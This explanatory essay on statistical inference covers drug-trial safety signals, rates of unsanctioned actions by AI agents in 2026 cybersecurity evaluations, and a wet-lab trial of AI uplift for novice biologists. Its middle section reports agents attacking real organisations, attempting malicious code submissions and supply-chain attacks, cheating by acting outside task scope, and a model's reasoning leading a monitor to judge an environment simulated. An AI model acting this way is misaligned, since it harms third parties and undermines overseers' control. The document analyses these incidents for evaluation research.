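Independent data did the most to settle a case, provided the new trial addressed the original doubt. APPROVe used a placebo, which removed the question about naproxen, and ELITE II had more than ten times as many deaths as ELITE. RECORD was large, but its main outcome was poorly suited to the question. Repeating the tolbutamide trial was hard to justify. Cornfield argued that critics could ethically repeat it if they really thought the evidence weak, but that doing so might be unethical if they found no important flaw.

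### How drug safety analysts sort adverse events

An adverse event is anything medically bad that happens to patients after they take a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Duan, Gajewski and colleagues, in *Statistical Evaluation of Causal Treatment Effect on the Incidence and Severity*, distinguish safety monitoring from signal detection. In safety monitoring, analysts follow an event of special interest, such as heart attacks in a trial of a painkiller. In signal detection, they compare the trial arms on every recorded event and flag the ones that need further investigation.

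The second task involves far more comparisons. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* calls adverse events that nobody specified in advance "emerging events", and says a single trial can have up to several hundred. It recommends treating their analysis as exploratory, because the trial lacks the power to test them and the usual corrections for multiple comparisons are too strict.

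VIGOR shows how strict a Bonferroni correction can be. Correcting for 300 events would set the threshold at 0.00017. The heart attack finding had a p-value of 0.0015, about nine times that threshold, and would have failed a correction for more than about 33 tests. Without a correction, 300 independent tests could produce up to 15 false alarms on average.

Analysts therefore use methods that take into account how events group by body system. Mehrotra and Heyse's double false discovery rate procedure, proposed in 2004, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method twice. The first step identifies body systems, such as the heart or the liver, in which at least one event stands out. The second tests the individual events within those systems. Berry and Berry's hierarchical model, also from 2004, estimates all the events together. If several heart problems are more common on the drug, the estimate for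 each one shrinks less than it would if only one were more common.

Counting events can also miss a harm. A drug might cause no more headaches than placebo but make them much worse. Duan and colleagues test occurrence and severity separately, then combine the p-values. With p-values of 0.04 for occurrence and 0.03 for severity, Fisher's method of combination multiplies them to get 0.0012 and converts that into an overall p-value:

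0.0012 × (1 − ln 0.0012) = 0.009

The severity test needs an extra assumption because it compares only patients who had the event. Random assignment does not balance those patients, since the drug may have caused the event in people who would not otherwise have had it. Duan and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the drug never prevents the event in anyone.

A flagged event is called a signal. The international definition quoted in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* requires a possible causal link "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". Analysts who call an event a signal are therefore committed to checking whether the drug caused it, but have not yet concluded that it did.

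### Reading a trial whose primary outcome failed

Unplanned findings get the most attention when a trial's main result is not significant, because researchers then look for something else to report.

A trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. The first CIBIS trial of the heart-failure drug bisoprolol, with just over 600 patients, was inconclusive, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.80 and a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.15. CIBIS II enrolled 2,647 patients and found a hazard ratio of 0.66, which lay inside the first trial's interval.

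The outcome may also have been badly chosen. PROactive tested pioglitazone, a relative of rosiglitazone, on a broad outcome that included leg amputations and surgery on blood vessels. There were 514 events on the drug and 572 on placebo (p = 0.08). For the more conventional combination of death, heart attack and stroke, there were 301 on the drug and 358 on placebo (p = 0.03). The broad outcome probably diluted a real effect, but the narrower one seems like the better choice partly because we already know its result.

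Regulators seldom accept a favourable result on another outcome when a trial fails on its primary one. An exception was CAPRICORN, a trial of carvedilol after heart attacks. It failed on its primary outcome of death or hospitalisation but showed fewer deaths (hazard ratio 0.77, p = 0.03), and the FDA approved the drug after much debate. The p-value was about the same as in ELITE, but the finding had stronger support because death had been the original primary outcome until the investigators changed it partway through, and other trials had already shown that similar drugs save lives.

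Subgroup findings deserve more suspicion than findings on secondary outcomes. If a drug has no effect overall but seems to help one group, it must usually seem to harm the rest, and drugs rarely help some patients while harming similar ones. The same reasoning applies to a harm confined to one subgroup. Kilo and colleagues made a post-hoc subgroup claim of this kind when they argued that all the excess deaths on tolbutamide occurred in a small group of patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

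### How often do unplanned signals hold?

These four cases give no base rate. They are famous because the drugs were widely used and the disputes were fierce. In three of them, a large trial, either new or already under way, supplied further data of a kind that is never available for most signals. People would seldom remember a harm that appeared in one small trial but not in the next.

Systematic studies of drug safety signals mostly start from data other than trial results. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* followed up 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found in databases of spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect a drug. The search found no study that confirmed any of them and one study that found no association. Hardly any of the 56 had been rigorously tested, so this does not show that they were all false alarms. Insani,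 Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, studied 172 signals that European regulators evaluated between 2012 and 2016. They write that only a few of the many potential signals reflect reactions that require regulatory action, such as a change to the label. But a regulator may leave a label unchanged because the evidence is limited, so this does not show how many signals were real either.

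Neither figure applies to harms found in randomised trials. A trial counts events in both arms, whereas spontaneous reports have no comparison group and miss most cases, about 94% by an estimate that Stegenga cites.

Even when a result is strong, the probability that the harm is real depends on the base rate. A two-sided p-value of 0.005, as in the tolbutamide trial, can multiply the odds of a harm by at most about 51, and only if the true effect is exactly the one observed. The probability that the harm is real is then at most 85% if the base rate is one in ten, and at most 34% if it is one in a hundred.

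## Separate the occurrence of a harmful action from its rate

People have heart attacks with or without a drug, so a single heart attack in a drug trial is weak evidence that the drug caused it, and researchers have to compare the rates in each arm. Some actions by AI agents have no such background rate. If an agent attacks a real organisation during a test and nobody told it to, one verified case is enough to show that the model can do this, and no significance test is needed.

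People often use a case like this to support broader claims. To say that a model attacks real targets in 8% of runs, evaluators need to count the runs in which it could have done so and explain how they chose those runs. To say that one model does it more often than another, they need to measure both rates under the same conditions. In several capability tests in 2026, models took actions that nobody had asked for, and these tests differ greatly in how well they support such claims.

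### What one verified event establishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one such case in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to break into simulated computer networks and had open internet access so that they could download tools. Some agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but failed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

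One genuine case refutes the claim that these models never do such things under these conditions, however many runs there were, because the claim implies that the probability of any case is zero. The only remaining doubt is whether the record is accurate, and here it is hard to dispute. AISI's security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic, staff read the agents' logs, a human maintainer had refused the code, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules.

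An unchecked flag from an automated judge is much weaker evidence than a confirmed case. Suppose a judge searches 100,000 runs, catches all 5 real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless runs. It will raise about 15 flags, and only about a third of them will be real. Searching more runs would not improve that proportion, but reviewers could remove the false flags by reading the flagged logs.

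A report of a real event can also claim too much. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although the prompts said there was no access. Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

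In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems for only about 1% of its actions. The logs establish that the model attacked a real system. Whether it knew the system was real is a separate question, and the experiments that address it have their own sources of error. AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, also says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

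### Ten runs, not nineteen actions

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, so 8.2% of runs had at least one. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 4.5% to 14.4% by the Wilson method and 4.0% to 14.6% by the exact Clopper-Pearson method.

Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give 15.6%, nearly twice as much, but that isn't a proportion, because one run can contain many actions. If one agent had taken 200 unsanctioned actions, the same division would give a "rate" above 100%. It is valid to report an average of 0.16 actions per run, but its interval can't be calculated with the formulas for a proportion. AISI wrote that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and mostly came from one sustained line of activity.

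Even the ten runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. The usual correction for clustering does not account for one run influencing later ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates. The totals do not contain enough information to calculate how much larger.

The rate also differs greatly between models, which the overall rate doesn't show. AISI reported 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and traced two of the actions to a single Sol run. The other figures were calculated by subtraction.

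| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on AISI's mix of models, and would have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others. The zero for the other five models is also less reassuring than it looks, because they averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 28% for a single model.

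Fisher's exact test for 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs against 1 of 35 for the other model gives a two-sided p-value of 0.020. This does not establish that Mythos 5 is more dangerous, because the comparison is post-hoc and the test treats the runs as independent. If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because the agents found what an earlier one had left behind, counting those four as clean would leave 5 of 43 against 1 of 35, with a one-sided p-value of 0.15. The test also assumes that both models faced equally difficult conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour. If Mythos 5 received more of the faulty prompts, part of the difference comes from the prompts.

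### Was the behaviour defined before anyone read the logs?

In the August case, a security alert led staff to one run, and they then searched all 122 and catalogued what they found. The boundary was also partly unwritten. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were not, but it did not specify which uses of the open internet were allowed.

Defining harm after seeing the results only slightly weakens the claim that something harmful happened, because the attempt to plant malicious code would count under any sensible definition. The rate becomes less reliable, since reviewers who have just seen a shocking case may count milder ones that they would otherwise have ignored. If a stricter definition removed three of the ten runs counted as harmful, the rate would fall from 8.2% to 5.7%.

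Anthropic, by contrast, began its review with a specific target. OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. It set this target after the runs but before it read the logs, which limits how far the findings could shape the definition.

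AISI's July 2026 study of cheating comes closer to measuring a rate. AISI defined cheating as acting outside the scope of the task, and reported that every model it tested for this had tried to cheat. The Decoder gives rates for five models. The lowest was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 17% if the runs were independent.

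GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. If each model had about 475 runs, the 95% interval for the difference is about −3 to +5 percentage points, so the study doesn't establish which cheats more. These rates also don't measure how often the models attack real people, because cheating here includes shortcuts within a simulated task.

### The September simulation

On 28 September, AISI published an evaluation titled *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks were simulated, so no live system was at risk.

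The August incident had made this kind of attack known before AISI published the new results, so the behaviour was not first discovered in these logs. The September figures are therefore better evidence about rates than the August ones. But without a dated plan, a reader can't tell whether AISI chose completed attacks as its main measure before it saw the results.

Help Net Security gives the percentages but not the number of runs. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The next smallest is 96. The counts of 14 and 3 are therefore reconstructed, not confirmed, but they allow a cautious calculation.

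The difference between 14 of 48 and 3 of 48 is 23 percentage points, with a 95% Newcombe interval of about 8 to 38 points and a two-sided p-value of 0.006 from Fisher's exact test. On the same assumption, the results do not show that GPT-5.5 is safer than Sol, because 0 of 48 against 3 of 48 has a two-sided p-value of 0.24.

Repeated runs of a few scenarios could weaken the comparison between Astra and Sol. If correlation between runs of the same scenario multiplied the variance by more than about 2.3, the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Four scenarios with 12 runs each and a correlation of 0.12 within each scenario would be enough. The increase in variance would be smaller if the scenarios that led to harmful actions by one model also led to them by the other, since part of the variation would cancel out.

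Completing an attack requires skill as well as willingness. If two models attempted attacks equally often, the one better at finishing them would have the higher rate of completed attacks. AISI reported that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the other two models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The rate of completed attacks may be the right measure of how dangerous a model is, but it depends on the model's skill and not only on how well it respects its limits.

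### Why OpenAI's tests put the models in the opposite order

OpenAI had reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. It tested whether the models, without production safeguards, would exceed their authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the numbers as 34 flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol.

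These results can all be correct, because each describes a model in a particular set of situations. Astra received about 6 serious flags per 10,000 coding tasks, but AISI saw it complete an attack in almost 3 of every 10 runs of a scenario that invited one. The models' ranking can also depend on which behaviour the evaluators count. Socket notes that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, even though Astra received fewer flags overall.

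The choice of scenario can also favour one model. A test built from an older model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected its earlier models to do worse on a set of adversarial prompts designed to defeat them. Its scope test drew on lessons from the Hugging Face incident, so the 48% for Sol may have a similar explanation. This kind of selection can't easily explain AISI's result, because it would normally make the newer model look better, and Astra did worse.

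A count of zero failures also needs to be reported with the number of cases tested. If OpenAI had run 50 cases, seeing no failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8% on that test (one-sided 95% confidence). OpenAI later revised its system card to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

When Anthropic first compared its own models in July, it noted that the newest had stopped once it realised its target was real, while two older ones had not. It warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison but called the pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When Anthropic later reran the newest model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the original stop may have been luck. A single run could show that the model was able to stop, but not how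 often it would.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a much better comparison, although the scenario came from a case in which Mythos 5 had already failed. Anthropic relied heavily on language models as judges in the investigation and trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates. A comparison can be more reliable than either of its rates if the judge makes the same errors for each model. For example, if a judge misses 30% of every model's harmful actions, each rate is too low but their ratio is still right.

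### From a rate in a test to a rate in use

AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block this kind of activity, so the resulting rate applies to the model without that protection. If a filter stopped 95% of attacks, Astra's 29.2% would become about 1.5%. But the filter's success rate needs its own evidence. Anthropic found that its current classifiers would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, but that result is also compatible with a filter that misses up to 63% of such attacks.

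The rate depends just as much on where a run starts. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed its unauthorised attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% is then closer to the rate among agents that have already failed by permitted means. If only one agent in five reached that point, and none attacked before it, the rate from a fresh start would be about 6%. Small changes to the instructions can also affect the rate. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the task's scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

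The rate in ordinary use also depends on how common such a scenario is, which more runs of it can't show. It is an average over situations:

rate in use = Σ (share of tasks in situation s) × (rate of harmful action in situation s)

If one task in 100,000 resembled AISI's simulation and the model never attacked in any other task, a rate of 29.2% would produce about three attacks per million tasks. Nobody has published the shares this formula requires. The rates may also differ outside a test. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that believes its targets are real.

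Reviewers' choice of which transcripts to count can change a rate by a factor of thousands. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found six that involved break-ins, across three incidents, or about one run in 23,500. It later discovered that it had left out some transcripts, found a fourth incident among them, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. That brought the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 3,000 because the second search included far more material in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible, not because Claude had become safer. A useful denominator would include only runs in which the model had a live connection and a task that gave it a reason to use that connection.

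AISI's selection worked in the opposite direction. AISI counted all 122 runs of the affected evaluation, but that evaluation drew attention because something went wrong in it. If AISI had run 20 evaluations of the same size and the other 19 were clean, the rate across all of them would be 10 in 2,440, or 0.4%. AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which would supply some of the runs missing from the denominator.

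A wide search can still miss cases. Anthropic's second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which is some evidence that few remain. But Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged, and automated reviewers can be misled. One of Anthropic's other automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A reviewer with the same weakness would tend to miss the cases in which a model argues most convincingly that nothing is wrong.

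## Worked reading of the 2025 wet-lab trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. The AI arm could use that summer's leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Both arms had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

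The tasks were a warm-up in measuring liquids, three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a final task of measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues made completion of all three core tasks the primary endpoint. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each one came from.

### What the trial could detect

The researchers expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. A one-sided test needs about 75 people per arm to detect that difference with 90% power, so the trial looked large enough. But only 5 of 76 people (6.6%) succeeded in the internet-only arm and 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the AI arm.

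| Core task | Expected, internet-only | Actual, internet-only | Expected, AI arm | Actual, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

The predicted success rate for the internet-only arm was close for growing cells but more than three times too high for the other two tasks. Hong and colleagues write that far more people succeeded at growing cells without AI than anticipated, which does not fit the 53% success rate they assumed in their power calculation.

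The low base rate reduced the trial's power to detect a relative effect far more than its power to detect an absolute one. At a base rate of 6.6%, the trial's Fisher's exact test has about 97% power if AI adds the planned 21.6 percentage points to the success rate, but only about 35% if AI multiplies the success rate by the planned factor of 2.15.

Hong and colleagues also calculated power after the trial, using the internet-only arm's actual success rate. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise in the success rate to about 12%, and about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%. Unlike observed power, these figures do not depend on the trial's own estimate of the effect, but they are too high for Fisher's test. Adding up the exact probabilities gives power of about 24% and 59%.

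With 5 successes in the internet-only arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 to reach significance. Significant estimates would also have been far too high. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the true rise would have been about 6 percentage points, but repeats of the trial that reached significance would have shown a rise of about 12 on average.

### What the null result rules out

The AI arm's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet-only arm's, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9 points. The risk ratio, the AI arm's success rate divided by the internet-only arm's, was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

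The result is strong evidence against the 21.6-point rise that the researchers planned for. It does not rule out a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, which lies just inside both intervals, or that AI made people much worse at the tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI arm would have put that arm ahead.

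The severity calculation gives about 0.99 for the claim that AI adds less than 10 points, about 0.92 for less than 5 points, and only about 0.64 for the claim that it doesn't help at all. As a non-inferiority test, the trial would pass with a 10-point margin and narrowly fail with a 5-point one, since the one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.4 points. Hong and colleagues did not set such a margin, and they note that there is no agreement on how much uplift for novices would be meaningful.

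### When the researchers planned each signal

Several other results favoured AI, and the trial's paperwork is enough to classify most of them. The researchers registered the study before participants started work, and registered a fuller analysis plan later, before anyone saw results by arm. Between the two registrations, they replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test because successes were so rare. After the laboratory work ended, they also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the materials they had supplied made the first target unrealistic. That change affects the primary endpoint, but they were still blinded when they made it, so they could not have chosen it to favour one arm.

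| Result | When planned | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks completed, p = 0.759 | Primary endpoint | At face value |
| Growing cells, everyone, p = 0.059 | Secondary, one of four tasks | 0.24 after a Bonferroni correction |
| Growing cells, regular attenders, p = 0.025 | Supporting analysis in the plan | 0.10 after correction, and open to selection by attendance |
| Cells grown about six days sooner, p = 0.02 | Exploratory analysis in the plan | As a lead, from the same people and task |
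| Pooled model, ratio of 1.42 | Post-hoc | As a lead |
| AI arm ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Not among the planned outcomes in the paper | As a lead, with the steps counted as linked |

Hong and colleagues chose not to correct for multiple comparisons because each task tests a different laboratory skill. That is reasonable for a reader who was interested in cell culture from the start, but most readers hear about this task because it had the smallest p-value of the four. The severity of "some uplift" on cell culture is about 0.94 if it was the only task of interest, and about 0.78 if it was the best of four independent tasks. Hong and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", which is more than a p-value of 0.059 supports. The faster times strengthen the case a little, but people who succeed sooner are also more likely to succeed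 before the trial ends, so time and success are not independent evidence.

### Selecting people by attendance

The p-value of 0.025 comes from the 128 people, 64 in each arm, who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this group, 51 people in the AI arm and 40 in the internet-only arm grew cells successfully. The gap widened from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points.

Selecting participants by attendance is risky because attendance comes after random assignment, so AI access may affect it. Suppose some struggling participants stopped coming because the models' bad advice discouraged them. The AI arm would then lose people who were going to fail, and its success rate would rise even if AI had helped nobody.

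The counts give no sign that this happened on a large scale. The restriction removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the internet-only arm, including 2 from each arm who had succeeded. But if just three of the AI arm's dropouts had left because of the models, and would otherwise have stayed and failed, including them would be enough to raise the p-value to about 0.07.

A smaller flaw in the definition of a regular attender is that people could also qualify by completing all five tasks, so success could put someone in the group. At most nine people could have qualified this way, since only nine completed the core tasks.

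Restricting the analysis to regular attenders measures how much AI helps people who persist, rather than how much it helps participants overall. The effect on people who persist matters because a determined attacker would presumably persist, but only the comparison of all participants is fully randomised.

### The pooled model

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. In this model, AI access multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. According to the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The interval for the primary endpoint's risk ratio has the same upper limit by coincidence.

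The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps on such a task. For the core tasks it estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although the observed ratio for completing all three was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, and the AI arm did better on four of the five. This is reasonable if help with one task is a good guide to help with another. The DNA assembly result is a reason to doubt that, because the AI arm did slightly worse on that task.

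The choice of model seems to matter less than the choice to pool the tasks at all, which the researchers made after the planned analyses had shown little. They compared four models and picked the one that best predicted held-out data, but all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

Active Site's summary follows the primary result with a range of 0.69 to 2.4, given as its best estimate for the average novice. This range appears to come from the post-hoc model. A reader who mistook it for the interval around the planned comparison, 0.24 to 2.62, would think the trial much more precise than it was.

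A modest ratio per task may also compound into a larger one for the whole sequence. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9.

### Counting 22 linked steps

Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to final success, and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm had the larger share of people reaching the step in 21 of the 22 cases. If each step were an independent fair coin flip, the AI arm would lead on at least 21 steps in about one in 182,000 trials.

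Results for the steps within a task are not independent. Nobody can reach the fifth step without passing the fourth, so an early lead tends to persist. Suppose AI did nothing except persuade ten more people to begin a seven-step task. If everyone who began then had the same chance of passing each step, the AI arm would be ahead on average at all seven, and one effect would be counted seven times. The tasks are also linked, because the same people did all of them, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, and in this trial they had to grow cells before they could produce virus. Even if the four tasks were independent and AI had no effect, the AI arm would lead on all four in about one trial in 16.

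The total also depends on how the tasks are divided into steps. In its summary of the same trial, Active Site reports that the AI arm was ahead at 16 of 17 steps. One of the 22 steps, in the virus task, required a score above 5% on one measurement. The planned milestone for that task was 25%. Ten people in each arm met that standard, so the AI arm, which was slightly larger, had a marginally lower pass rate.

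The researchers' ordinal regression handles the steps better, because it uses only the furthest step each person reached in each task. It gives probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further, depending on the task. This moderately supports the idea that AI helps novices get started. In the DNA task, for instance, the AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner. But it requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet-only arm, so starting sooner did not lead to more success.

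### How forecasters read it

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked 77 people to predict the trial's primary result before it was known. The superforecasters in the title are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Median forecast, internet-only | Median forecast, AI arm |
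|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts for the AI arm were clearly too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, 4 or fewer of 77 people would succeed in about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen in only about 4 in 1,000 trials. The median forecast of 12% for the internet-only arm was above the observed rate but compatible with the data, since the 95% interval for that arm runs from 2.8% to 14.5%.

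The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate and to multiply it by 2.25. The trial's result rules out the 15-point increase, but a ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval for the risk ratio. Part of the forecasters' mistake was to overestimate how often novices would succeed, with or without AI.

Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again after revealing the result. Their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. A small change seems right, because the trial provides evidence about whether one generation of models gives a large uplift, and the risk of an outbreak depends on many other things.

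### How the authors and their critics read it

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion but were "associated with a modest performance benefit". The first claim follows from the planned analysis if "substantially" means something like the planned 21.6 points. The second claim rests on secondary and post-hoc results, which mostly point in the same direction but come from the same 153 people.

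Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for METR that the result is valuable because it surprised most experts and established how well novices do without AI, which had been in dispute. He thinks the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But he warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because participants are slow to learn to use it and other developers need months to build tools around a new model. He proposes running such trials about every six months.

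The usage data do not settle whether that warning applies here. In the AI arm, 40% of people never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. The odds ratio for each standard deviation of extra use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. That interval is too wide to count as evidence against a simple link between use and success, which is how Hong and colleagues interpret the result. People who were struggling may also have asked the models more questions, which would hide a benefit.

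Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained by doing laboratory work. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists should not rely on this barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of novices working without AI or a teacher grew cells. But only 6.6% of that group completed all three core tasks, so combining several skills was difficult, at least within eight weeks.

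The researchers tested novices on separate tasks, with equipment and materials provided, and caution that the result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. Righetti adds that trials of AI help for teams of experts will be needed and will be much harder to run.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports an earlier, smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

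On the first attempt, 3 of 5 people with AI completed the three-day procedure, compared with 1 of 5 with only the internet (one-sided p = 0.26). After a second attempt, the totals were 4 and 3 (p = 0.50). If success also requires laboratory confirmation of the protein, those totals fall to 3 and 2 (p = 0.50). With one success in the internet-only group, the difference would have been significant only if all five people with AI had succeeded. The pilot therefore gives almost no information about the size of any uplift. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden a difference.

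The Los Alamos researchers prefer describing what happens to running significance tests. They say that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They want to record the mistakes people make at each stage and how AI changes those mistakes. In early sessions, for example, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

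Observations like this can explain a result and suggest safeguards, but they cannot show whether AI helped overall. An observer can see a model give someone good advice, but not what that person would have done without it. Variation between people is also a reason to randomise more of them. A study can collect such observations and also test for an overall effect, as the Active Site trial did by keeping the chat logs and comparing randomised groups.

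The pilot's researchers recommend dividing a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. This would have made the 22 steps easier to interpret, because a failure at the start would not have carried through to every later step.

### What newer models might change

SecureBio and the research institute RAND have now done some of the work on mechanisms by analyzing the Active Site logs of participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, had already described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

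This matters because newer models can correct bad advice more easily than they can supply manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, a 2026 model gives the right materials and method for assembling DNA, where an older one got them wrong.

The trial's counts show how much that one task may have mattered. In the AI arm, 14 people produced the virus, which they could attempt only after growing cells, but only 4 of them also assembled the DNA. In the internet-only arm, 9 people produced the virus and 5 of them also assembled the DNA. If better advice had enabled all 14 to assemble the DNA, the AI arm's success rate would have been 18% instead of 5%, and the difference from the internet-only arm would have been significant. The 18% is an upper limit, because even perfect advice would not enable everyone to complete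 the task. The comparison of 4 in 14 with 5 in 9 is also post-hoc.

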